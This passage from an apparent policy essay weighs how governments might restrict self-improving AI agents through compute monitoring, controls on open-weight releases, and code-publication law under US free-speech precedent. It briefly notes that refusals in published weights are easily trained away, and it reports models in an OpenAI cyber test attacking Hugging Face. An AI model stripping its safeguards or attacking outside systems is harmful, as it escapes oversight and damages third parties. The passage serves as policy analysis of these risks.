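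The EU's capability test also has no fixed level, according to the Commission, because it covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that qualifies today could therefore stop qualifying in two years without becoming any less dangerous. To cover people who improve last year's models, a trigger would have to be based on an absolute capability, such as finding serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.

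These tests are most practical where many people depend on the same model or scaffold. A regulator could test a popular open-weight model once, along with the few scaffolds that most people use, and learn something about thousands of projects that it could not test one by one.

### Monitoring small clusters

Cloud companies already record who uses how many of their chips, for how long and at what power, because they need this for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable for oversight today. Identity checks on customers, like those at banks, need some more work, mainly because no provider sees what a customer rents elsewhere.

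One proposal he describes, by Egan and Heim, would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At the speed assumed above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A warning set at 1% of that would come at 70,000 chip-hours, but the start-up's fine-tuning uses only about 2,100. The method suits frontier-scale training and could be extended to mid-sized companies, but a warning set low enough to catch the start-up, at 2,000 chip-hours, would also flag every other customer with a $6,000 bill.

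The revoked executive order had a similar limit, since its reporting rules applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A server with eight H100s reaches less than a ten-thousandth of that.

The table combines Ansari's ratings with what each measure could tell a regulator about a group that uses eight chips.

| Measure | Readiness, according to Ansari | If the group rents the chips | If the group owns the chips |
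|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Usable now | Shows how much it computes, not why | Nothing |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Shows who it is | Nothing, unless sellers check buyers too |
| Classifying workloads | Usable now with cooperative customers | Can separate AI training from other work | Nothing |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Adds little to the billing records | Too small to stand out |
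| Chip registry | Near-term | Names the cloud company as owner | Names the group, but not its activity |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | Could measure total computation | Could do the same, but only on new chips |
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Adds little | Works, but takes an inspector's time at every site |

Nearly every method that works today requires the group to rent its chips. The main hope for chips that people own is a meter built into the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to spread it widely enough. Even if they started now, the meter would not be widespread before about 2032, and millions of older chips would still lack it. It also could not distinguish an agent that rewrites itself from one that fixes someone's website, because both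 use inference.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of directly monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that 15 already rest on technology in commercial use at large providers. One of the 15 is a record of each customer's token use. A provider can combine that record with the number of active parameters to calculate the customer's inference FLOP using the formula above. But the ratings assume a commercial provider that cooperates. For an open-weight model on someone's own machine, the paper finds no shared monitoring and relies instead on chip controls, which are not ready.

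These ratings are largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the 20 in the inference study, agreed exactly on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. But the conclusion about small clusters does not depend much on the exact scores, because a cloud company has no records of a computer it does not run.

### The cost in privacy and effort

A monitor would have to look at content to find self-improvement among small users. An agent that edits its own scaffold produces the same kind of computation as any other coding agent, and only the files and instructions show which program it is editing. Ansari thinks such monitoring is more like surveillance of communications than financial reporting, and considers it unresolved whether existing privacy laws would allow it.

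A detector for AI self-improvement would also flag mostly innocent customers. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who try to hide what they are doing. Self-improvement is much harder to detect than training. Even if a detector were equally accurate, and 100 out of 100,000 small customers were working on self-improvement, it would correctly flag 95 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. An investigator would have to go through more than 50 cases to find a real one, and that one would probably be a harmless university experiment.

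The rules would also be hardest on the people with the fewest resources to comply. A frontier company has lawyers and a compliance department, but a doctoral student who needs a permit for every fine-tuning run may choose another topic. Ansari cites other researchers' warnings that central control over computing power could help established companies suppress academic and open-source work, and could also help authoritarian governments.

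Ordinary records are easier to justify. If cloud companies verify who their customers are and keep usage data for a limited time, investigators can trace a rented cluster after a serious incident without anyone having read its users' files beforehand. This adds little burden, since the companies already collect most of the data. It would not prevent the first incident, and it would not help if the cluster were privately owned.

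## Can rules reach open-weight models, including those released abroad?

People who run a capable model on their own chips usually start with weights that a large developer has published. A government can influence what developers in its jurisdiction publish next and make the largest published models harder to run, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have come mainly from China, so American and European regulators often have little say over their release.

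### What a developer gives up at release

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can watch how people use the model, refuse requests, ban customers, fix a fault for everyone at once and switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these powers, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. It can still publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

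Published weights don't reliably keep their safeguards, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away quickly and cheaply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (2025) that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, already offered thousands of versions of advanced models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. If a developer trained a model to refuse to plan its successor's training, anyone with the weights could remove that refusal too.

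A licence could also forbid self-improvement experiments. Some open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4, already come with restrictions on use. A start-up with customers would probably obey such a clause, and a university's lawyers might insist on compliance, but the developer can't see what a hobbyist does with a downloaded model.

Ordinary safety rules fit open-weight models awkwardly, as a bill from the summer of 2026 shows. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its users in a crisis. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi supports the bill but points out that it covers only models that a company hosts. The requirement doesn't apply to open-weight models because nobody could meet it.

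Permanence also benefits users, especially researchers. A provider can change or retire a hosted model in the middle of a study, but a downloaded one stays the same, so a university group can fairly compare its agent before and after the agent rewrites itself. AISI adds that some safety research needs the weights. thezvi would rather let selected researchers inspect a model's internals without putting the weights online. That would help safety researchers but not start-ups or hobbyists, and the weights could still leak.

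### How far open-weight models trail

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, had earlier estimated three months and about 7 points. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days after Kimi's release. The confidence intervals are wide (Kimi's runs from 148.4 to 159.3), so the lag is only a rough average.

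One weakness of the 10^25 FLOP threshold is that capable open-weight models can fall below it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and that several other open-weight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and OpenAI took between 4 and 5 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, not far below the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored six months earlier. GPT-5 may have taken eleven times as much compute, although Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. Because these open-weight models are below the threshold, the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would not stop anyone from fine-tuning them.

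On cyber tasks, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long exercises than short tasks. But the long exercise is probably closer to the work of a self-improving agent, which has to carry out a long plan without help.

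AISI also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump in cyber capability that closed models made in April 2026. The warning looks justified so far. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 set a record for open-weight models but was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks.

American open-weight models are further behind. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored clearly below the slightly older Kimi K2.6 in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. The table lists prominent open-weight models released between spring and summer 2026.

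| Model | Maker and country | Released | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | Summer | Best open-weight model on cyber tasks when tested, well behind the American frontier | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | June | Four to seven months behind on cyber tasks | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | Spring | Five months behind on short cyber tasks, further behind on long ones | AISI |
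| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI, China | April | 53.9 on the Artificial Analysis index | Tom's Hardware |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, United States | June | 47.7 on the same index | Tom's Hardware |

None of these figures measures AI research, and AISI says its results support no conclusions about other capabilities. The most relevant evidence comes from the coding agents. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models made the edits in the Mendel Gödel Machine's main runs and in ELITE's $8 runs, so models of this class can evidently improve a scaffold. It is much less clear that they could plan the training of a stronger model.

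Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that people who have a model's weights can use the model but can't improve it, whereas a frontier lab could. That seems right for training a new flagship model, but people with the weights can still improve the model through scaffolds and fine-tuning.

Open-weight models are also cheap enough to run in a loop. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, 100 million tokens of the network exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A group could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one run with Claude. Each run would get worse results, but making many attempts and keeping the best can still work when a lot of them fail.

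### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made open weights a political dispute. The White House was considering restrictions on Chinese models, and on 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter against restricting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 companies among its signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign.

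The letter argues that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It lists "self-improving models" as one way organisations can keep the value they create. The signatories probably mean a company that keeps tuning a model on its own data, but a broad ban on self-improvement could cover such tuning too.

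The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It responds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find flaws that one company would miss.

thezvi replies that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. He thinks the safety case for open-source software mostly doesn't carry over to weights. The difference is easy to see: a programmer can read source code, find the mistake and repair it, whereas nobody can simply read a dangerous ability off billions of numbers. He also expects that if sufficiently capable models circulate without restrictions, governments will end up watching people instead, so withholding the weights would leave everyone freer.

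The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that the most instructive incident of the summer involved no open weights. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was running in an internal cyber test had attacked Hugging Face. The incident is a good argument against assuming that closed models are safe. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model responsible. No developer could do that with a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

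Astral Codex Ten takes a position between the two camps. It argues that governments rarely act before a disaster but react strongly after a small one, so opponents of open weights should save their political capital and wait. It predicts that hackers or an inept bioterrorist would do limited damage with an open-weight model, and that a ban would follow. The post doesn't apply this reasoning to a takeover by superintelligent AI, which might give no warning. But it expects closed models to keep a lead of about six months, during which aligned closed models could help people prepare.

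A ban imposed after the first disaster would come too late for every model already released. Waiting therefore works only if those models can do no more than limited damage, even after people have spent years improving their scaffolds.

### Before release

Testing before release is the only chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model completely. At present, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to test. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss and fine-tuned a version of it to perform malicious tasks. It released gpt-oss after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks but reported no comparable tests.

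OpenAI's comparison with existing models is reasonable for a single release but would make a poor general rule. If one developer publishes a more dangerous model, the next can say that its own adds little risk, so every careless release anywhere in the world raises the level of danger the rule permits.

Özcan and colleagues propose shared, tiered standards that would set stricter conditions for more capable models. Developers might give the weights of the most capable models only to verified users for approved purposes. Such staged access would suit a university group, which has an address and a research plan, but it would work only as long as no verified user leaked the weights.

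Anthropic wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. In the statement, Amodei says that the company has never advocated a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Astral Codex Ten finds this position ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The objection is fair, since a mandatory test would ban the publication of any model that fails it, though this may be what a safety rule should do. In the United States, such a ban might also face a free-speech challenge.

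Self-improvement also makes it harder to test what a model can do. The Mendel Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold nearly doubled its Qwen model's score on one set of problems, so an evaluator who had tested the model only with the starting scaffold would have badly underestimated it. Evaluators could fine-tune the model and try the best existing scaffolds, but they can't test scaffolds that haven't been invented yet. They would need a wide safety margin, which would block some harmless models.

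Testing does not affect models that have already been released. It would protect against the misuse of new models by research teams in any country, because an unpublished model is unavailable everywhere. But one foreign developer outside the testing system can supply them with a similarly capable model.

### Model hubs and cloud companies

Once a model is released, most people download its weights from a website or pay a cloud company to run it for them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that Hugging Face, one such website, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, including many fine-tuned versions of other models. A regulator could require a site like this to remove a model or to publish test results with it. Removal would reduce casual use, but existing copies would keep working, and their owners could upload them elsewhere under another name.

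Cloud companies are a more effective point of control for the largest models. At one byte per parameter, the 550 billion parameters of Nemotron 3 Ultra take up 550 gigabytes, so the model needs at least seven H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A gaming card has at most 32 gigabytes, so a hobbyist who has downloaded the weights still has to rent a server, and the company that owns the server could refuse to run the model. A rule for cloud companies can therefore restrict the use of copies that people already have, which measures taken before release cannot do.

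This control does not reach smaller models. The Qwen model used in the Mendel Gödel Machine has 35 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card.

A cloud rule also applies only within the country that adopts it. Gomes cites a survey that found cloud regions with AI chips in 30 countries. If American companies refused to run a model, an American member of an international team could ask a colleague in one of the other countries to run it and send back the results. The US government could forbid its residents to take part, but it would have to find out about the collaboration to enforce the ban.

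Commercial incentives would also push the business of running open-weight models abroad. *我们需要警惕一种情形* ("We need to be wary of one scenario"), a 2026 column on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), quotes estimates by Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chip company Broadcom. He estimates that open-weight models account for about half of all the tokens that AI systems process, but only $30 billion of the $150 billion in yearly revenue. Much of the $30 billion goes to American cloud companies that run Chinese models. The column predicts that if the United States closed its clouds to these models, the work would move to data centres in countries with looser supervision.

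### At the border

A national ban on foreign models would reach businesses first. An American start-up that had built its product on Kimi K2.6 would have to delete its copy and switch to an American model, which might be weaker, or risk a penalty. A university would probably comply too. A hobbyist could keep a copy with little risk of discovery.

Even Amodei, whose company competes with the Chinese developers, calls such a ban on business use the wrong remedy. The people who would use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, because the ban would stop start-ups, which are relatively easy to supervise, but not hobbyists or foreign laboratories.

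An American ban on Chinese models would also affect researchers in the same field unevenly. ELITE comes from researchers in China and Saudi Arabia who tested it on both Chinese and American models. The ban would not affect their work, but a researcher in California who repeated the DeepSeek experiment to check the result might be breaking the law.

Export controls on chips mainly affect future models. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because Chinese companies can't make enough of their own to train models stronger than American ones. A ban could lengthen the lag behind American models, but it would do little about models that are already public, because running them takes far fewer chips than training them did. A team with members in several countries can also put its computers wherever the rules allow.

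These controls have a mixed record. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite severe restrictions, and Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which together could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in less than two months at the H100 speed used earlier. But all of the network's chips would barely reach that threshold, which the largest American training runs have passed many times over, so smuggling on this scale weakens the controls but does not defeat them.

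Amodei also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, blocking it would delay future open-weight models, including those that small groups later download. The July letter defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for governments to act only against unlawful extraction. Amodei says he agrees with the letter on targeted measures, so the dispute is less about the law than about how much of the Chinese progress is stolen.

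### Whether restriction hides the problem

Gomes thinks restricting open weights can backfire. If people can't get a model through supervised channels and have no good alternative, they turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies, where nobody can audit them. He also stresses that many countries can't train advanced models themselves. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, so open weights are one of the few ways for poorer countries to adapt advanced AI to their own needs.

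His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions fail to reduce the danger. Besides the smuggling case, he cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey doesn't show how many employees would have used the tools if they had been allowed. If a restriction cut the number of people running a dangerous model from 1,000 to 300, the remaining 300 would be harder to detect, but the world might still be safer.

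For self-improvement, his argument is strongest when the restricted activity is mostly harmless. A ban on downloading ordinary coding models would lead many students and start-ups to download them secretly, with very little gain in safety. His argument is weaker for a model that could do severe damage even if only a few people had it.

Gomes would keep weights widely available and put the controls into the chips. The chips would log large training runs, check in regularly with an authority and, for the most capable models, run only approved copies. The last rule is hard to reconcile with his defence of openness, because a model that runs only in approved copies is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. Downloading the file isn't enough to use it. People could also keep running today's models on older chips without these controls.

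### Agreements between states

Only an agreement between governments could apply the same rule to an American developer, a Chinese laboratory and a team with members in both countries. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that would have stopped Kimi K2.5 and every other open-weight model for which Epoch AI's figures appear above. Gomes proposes a less drastic option, an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

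Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons. The US-China dialogue on AI would be an obvious place to raise the idea. But he also wants to deny China the chips it needs to catch up, and China could reasonably ask why it should accept safety rules from a rival that is trying to hold it back.

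The columnist on Phoenix shares this distrust, bluntly accusing Amodei and Altman of using the danger of AI as a pretext to write their companies' lead into law and eliminate open-weight competition. The columnist argues that only a few rich American laboratories could afford the audits and release permits, and also distrusts the American defenders of open weights, believing they want to keep the world's AI running on American chips. The column appeared on a self-publishing service, so it is not evidence of official Chinese policy, and its claim that Anthropic wants to abolish open weights contradicts the company's stated position. Still, a negotiator would have to answer the charge. Applying the same tests to closed American models, with Chinese experts among the evaluators, would be more convincing than another assurance.

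A treaty could require its members to remove a model from their hubs and clouds, and to stop their residents from working around the rule with colleagues abroad, but it would not erase private copies. If talks took two years and open models' lag behind closed ones stayed at four months, people would by then have downloaded models about as capable as the best closed models of August 2028.

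## Can a government restrict the code of self-modifying agents?

Researchers post the scaffolds of self-improving agents on the same websites that host millions of other programs. The US government could probably ban people from running some of this code. Banning its publication would be much harder, because American courts treat readable code as a form of speech and copies spread faster than courts act. Either ban would first need a definition that covers the right programs.

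### Three definitions and four programs

Suppose a legislature considers three wordings for a restriction: code that edits itself, code that improves an AI system, and code that trains a successor without human approval. It could test each wording on four programs: an automatic bug-fixer, which runs a project's tests and rewrites the faulty lines; a hyperparameter search, which trains a model many times with different settings and keeps the settings that work best; a compiler that compiles itself; and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM).

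| Program | "Edits itself" | "Improves an AI system" | "Trains a successor without human approval" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-fixer | Only if someone runs it on its own code | Only if someone runs it on AI software | No |
| Hyperparameter search | No | Yes | Arguably yes |
| Self-compiling compiler | Arguably yes | Only if it compiles AI software | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Arguably no | Yes | No |

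Read literally, the first wording does not cover the DGM, although it seems to fit Zhang and colleagues' description of the DGM in its code repository as a system that "iteratively modifies its own code". Each agent edits a copy of itself and stays unchanged, and the program that picks the parents does not change either. A court might read the wording more broadly, but that reading would also cover the compiler, which replaces itself with a new version.

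A restriction on "code that improves an AI system" would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), but it would also cover hyperparameter search, which students do for coursework, and scripts that delete duplicates from training data. A bug-fixing program would be legal or illegal depending on whether the software it was fixing was part of an AI system.

The third wording comes closest to what people fear, but it doesn't cover the DGM, which involves no model training. It may cover the hyperparameter search, which can train a hundred models overnight and pick the best one without human involvement. A company could avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" before each run.

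A better definition might cover software in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites its own program, or copies of it, and puts the new versions to use without a person approving each one. That would include the DGM and exclude the compiler and the hyperparameter search. It would also include a home assistant that writes itself new tools, but would miss two agents that rewrite each other. The definition does not depend on how dangerous the software is, so the legislature would still need a separate test for that.

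A criminal law must also be clear enough for an ordinary person to know what it forbids. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit found that New Jersey's law against distributing files for 3D-printed guns met this standard because it specified both a form (computer-aided design files and other digital models) and a function (programming a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts). Self-improving agents have no special file format. The DGM is mostly Python and shell scripts, as are many harmless programs. A definition would therefore have to rely on function alone, and the function depends partly on what the user tells the program to work on.

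### Code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech. If a law targets speech for its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. If the law targets something else and burdens speech only incidentally, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to burden not substantially more speech than necessary. Between 1999 and 2001, three federal appeals courts considered how these rules apply to code.

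Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" it, which under the rules could include posting it online. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges held that cryptographers express ideas in source code, the version of a program that people write and read, as mathematicians do in equations. They struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) because it gave officials unlimited discretion, let an application referred to the president wait indefinitely, and barred courts from reviewing a refusal. The judges called their holding narrow, said that much software is surely not expressive, and left open which level of scrutiny applies.

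*Bernstein* has no legal force because the court withdrew the opinion later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts this history in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* and complains that Silicon Valley has reduced the case to the slogan "code is speech". In his view, the case shows only that something can be code and still be speech.

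Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department allowed him to export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but said that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further than *Bernstein*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It called for intermediate scrutiny, which would require the government to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them directly. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without applying that test because the government had just amended the rules.

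The government's side won the third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Eight film studios sued him under a 1998 law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but distinguished it from a recipe, because a cook has to read and understand a recipe, while anyone can run a program with a single click. Because the law targeted what DeCSS does and not what programmers might learn from it, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a ban on posting the program and on knowingly linking to it. Congress could have punished only the people who used DeCSS to gain unauthorised access, but under intermediate scrutiny it did not have to choose the least restrictive option.

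### Publishing code and running it

A ban on running self-modifying agents is the easiest restriction to defend. The Second Circuit wrote that what a programmer communicates to a computer is never protected speech. A clearly worded law against running certain agents would therefore probably survive a free-speech challenge, even if a professor was running them.

A licensing office that had to approve self-improvement code before publication would face the objections in *Bernstein*. The Ninth Circuit said such a scheme needs a short, fixed deadline, prompt review by a judge, and a rule that the censor must go to court and prove its case. An agency that took months to assess a new scaffold would fail the first requirement.

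A ban on distributing code has a better chance if it targets what the code does when run, as in *Corley*. But under the standard in *Junger*, the government would need evidence of harm, not just conjecture. DeCSS unlocked a film the first time anyone used it, while the published runs of the DGM have produced better scores on programming tests. Several more steps would have to follow before the feared harm occurred. A publication ban would probably fail on today's evidence, though it might succeed after a serious incident.

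Banning papers that explain the method would be even harder. The Ninth Circuit thought that stopping the flow of scientific ideas would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

Coding agents have weakened the Second Circuit's distinction between a program and a recipe. An agent can turn a plain-English description into a working program, and the person who asks for it doesn't have to understand either one. Part of a scaffold is itself plain English, since the DGM's repository includes a folder of written instructions for the model. A government could argue that plain-English descriptions now deserve less protection because they work almost like code. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument before coding agents existed. It expected computers to obey spoken commands soon, and did not think this should give the government unlimited power to restrain speech.

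The most important recent ruling is the Third Circuit's February 2026 decision on gun files. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol, argued that all computer code is protected expression. The judges disagreed, holding that the First Amendment can cover code only if the person claiming protection shows that the restricted use of it is expressive. They upheld the dismissal of the case because the company had not supplied enough facts about its files. According to News2A's *Newly Composed Third Circuit Issues Decision in NJ Case Regarding 3D Files*, courts should look at the code's nature, context and purpose, who is communicating, and to whom.

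Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code, because the Third Circuit had not previously said that code could be speech. But the ruling is less protective than *Junger*, which required only the possibility of expressive use. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

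The Third Circuit's test should be easy to pass for a university group that publishes its agent with a paper so that other researchers can check the result. It would be harder for a start-up that sells a ready-made self-improving agent to customers who never read the code. A hobbyist who uploads a program without comment is between the two.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that publishing weights is generally not protected as speech. People write source code partly for each other to read, but even experts can't read weights, which are mainly used to make a computer do something. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct, not speech.

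The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a joint comment warning a federal agency that courts might find that export controls on published weights unconstitutionally obstruct scientific dialogue. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

Users of a model may have rights too. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends the outputs of AI systems as protected speech, and if that is right, taking away the weights could take away access to speech. Rozenshtein accepts part of this, agreeing that the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its machine code. But he thinks most users don't need the weights, since they use closed models or reach a model through the cloud. His argument works well for people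 who want a chatbot but poorly for researchers who study the weights themselves.

Rozenshtein seems right that there is no general right to distribute weights. But the Third Circuit's test depends on how people use the code, so a researcher who shares a fine-tuned model so that colleagues can examine its internals has a reasonable claim to protection. Until a court rules on weights directly, the best guess is that the government may restrict them more freely than scaffolds. This is fairly convenient for regulators, because most of an agent's ability comes from the model.

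Even a duty to report can raise a free-speech problem, because it compels a company to speak. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is on appeal.

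### Export rules and published code

American export controls have long had a large exception for published material. As the Ninth Circuit noted in *Bernstein*, the ordinary rules exempted software that was publicly available or came from fundamental research. Encryption software did not get these exemptions. The general exclusion still exists, so the export rules normally don't cover a self-improving agent whose code is free for anyone to download.

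The exclusion matters to universities because "exporting" software includes showing it to a foreign national inside the United States. Without the exclusion, an American professor might need a licence before a Chinese doctoral student could open their research group's repository.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended export controls to model weights for the first time. The rule required a licence to send most countries the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

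Gomes calls the exemption for published weights a paradox. It did give companies a strange incentive to publish, since a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have released them to everyone without one. The exemption is still understandable, because licensing one shipment achieves nothing once everyone has the file. The current administration has apparently made a similar choice. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) cites reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing frontier models do not apply to open-weight models.

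The European Union has no equivalent of the American cases on code. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and scientific research, but governments may restrict both by law if the restriction serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. A European court would therefore spend less time on whether code is speech and more on whether a milder rule would work. A publication ban might be somewhat more likely to survive a court challenge there than in the United States, though a broad one could still fail as disproportionate. The EU's export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses generally exempt public-domain software and basic scientific research, so an EU government would probably need a new law to restrict published agents.

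### Copies and rebuilds

Even a valid publication ban would come late for the agents that already exist. By August 2026, about 2,200 GitHub users had starred (roughly, bookmarked) the DGM's original repository. Another account held a full copy with the same five recorded changes, and a third repository, also called *DGM*, held an individual developer's version. All three are on GitHub, so one order to the company could remove every public copy there, but private copies would survive, as with published weights.

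Researchers can also build similar self-modifying agents without copying any code. Wang and colleagues have published the code of their Huxley-Gödel Machine too. A ban on specific files would miss such systems, and a ban on the method would again need a good definition.

AI may soon make rebuilding cheap, but the one recorded attempt was not impressive. In *Build `open-dgm`* (DK, 2026), a user of a crowdfunding site asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to write a new open-source DGM from a long description and an attached paper. The build ran for 48 minutes on 10 October, produced eight source files and ran out of credits. The site also reported that it could not host the result, but this proves little because the user had requested a command-line program, not a website. The build may have failed more because of its budget than because the task was difficult.

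The studios in *Corley* also had trouble controlling copies. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, had written DeCSS with two anonymous programmers he met online. Within months, hundreds of websites offered it. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, but some sites refused. The studios then won their case against Corley, but the injunction bound him and his company, not Johansen's two collaborators or readers abroad who had already downloaded the program.

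### What happened with encryption

The closest precedent is the American attempt to control encryption in the 1990s. The government wanted to keep strong encryption from foreign armies, terrorists and criminals, so it required licences for export and counted most internet posting as export. Printed source code was exempt, but the same code on a floppy disk needed a licence. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. The government also opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread over the internet, but dropped it in 1996 without charging him. It relaxed the export rules in January 2000.

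The controls did not stop people from getting strong encryption, but they influenced institutions. The Ninth Circuit found ample evidence that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves, and software vendors avoided criticising the officials who decided on their licences. American companies also sold deliberately weakened versions of their products abroad, which left ordinary foreign users less secure.

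Encryption was in one respect harder to control than self-improving agents are, because a copy of PGP worked on its own on any home computer, while a scaffold needs a capable model. The DGM's original code requires access keys from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the dependence on those companies is easy to remove, since Ren and colleagues reran the DGM on a model from DeepSeek, whose weights are public.

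### Deterring only institutions and firms

A supporter of restrictions could reply that a law does not have to stop every hobbyist. Universities and companies have the most skilled people and the most chips, and they usually obey the law. Even Defense Distributed, a company that exists largely to defy gun control, took its files offline within days after New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action in July 2018. It later put them back, but it now screens visitors and refuses to send files to unlicensed people in New Jersey. A university's lawyers would surely comply too.

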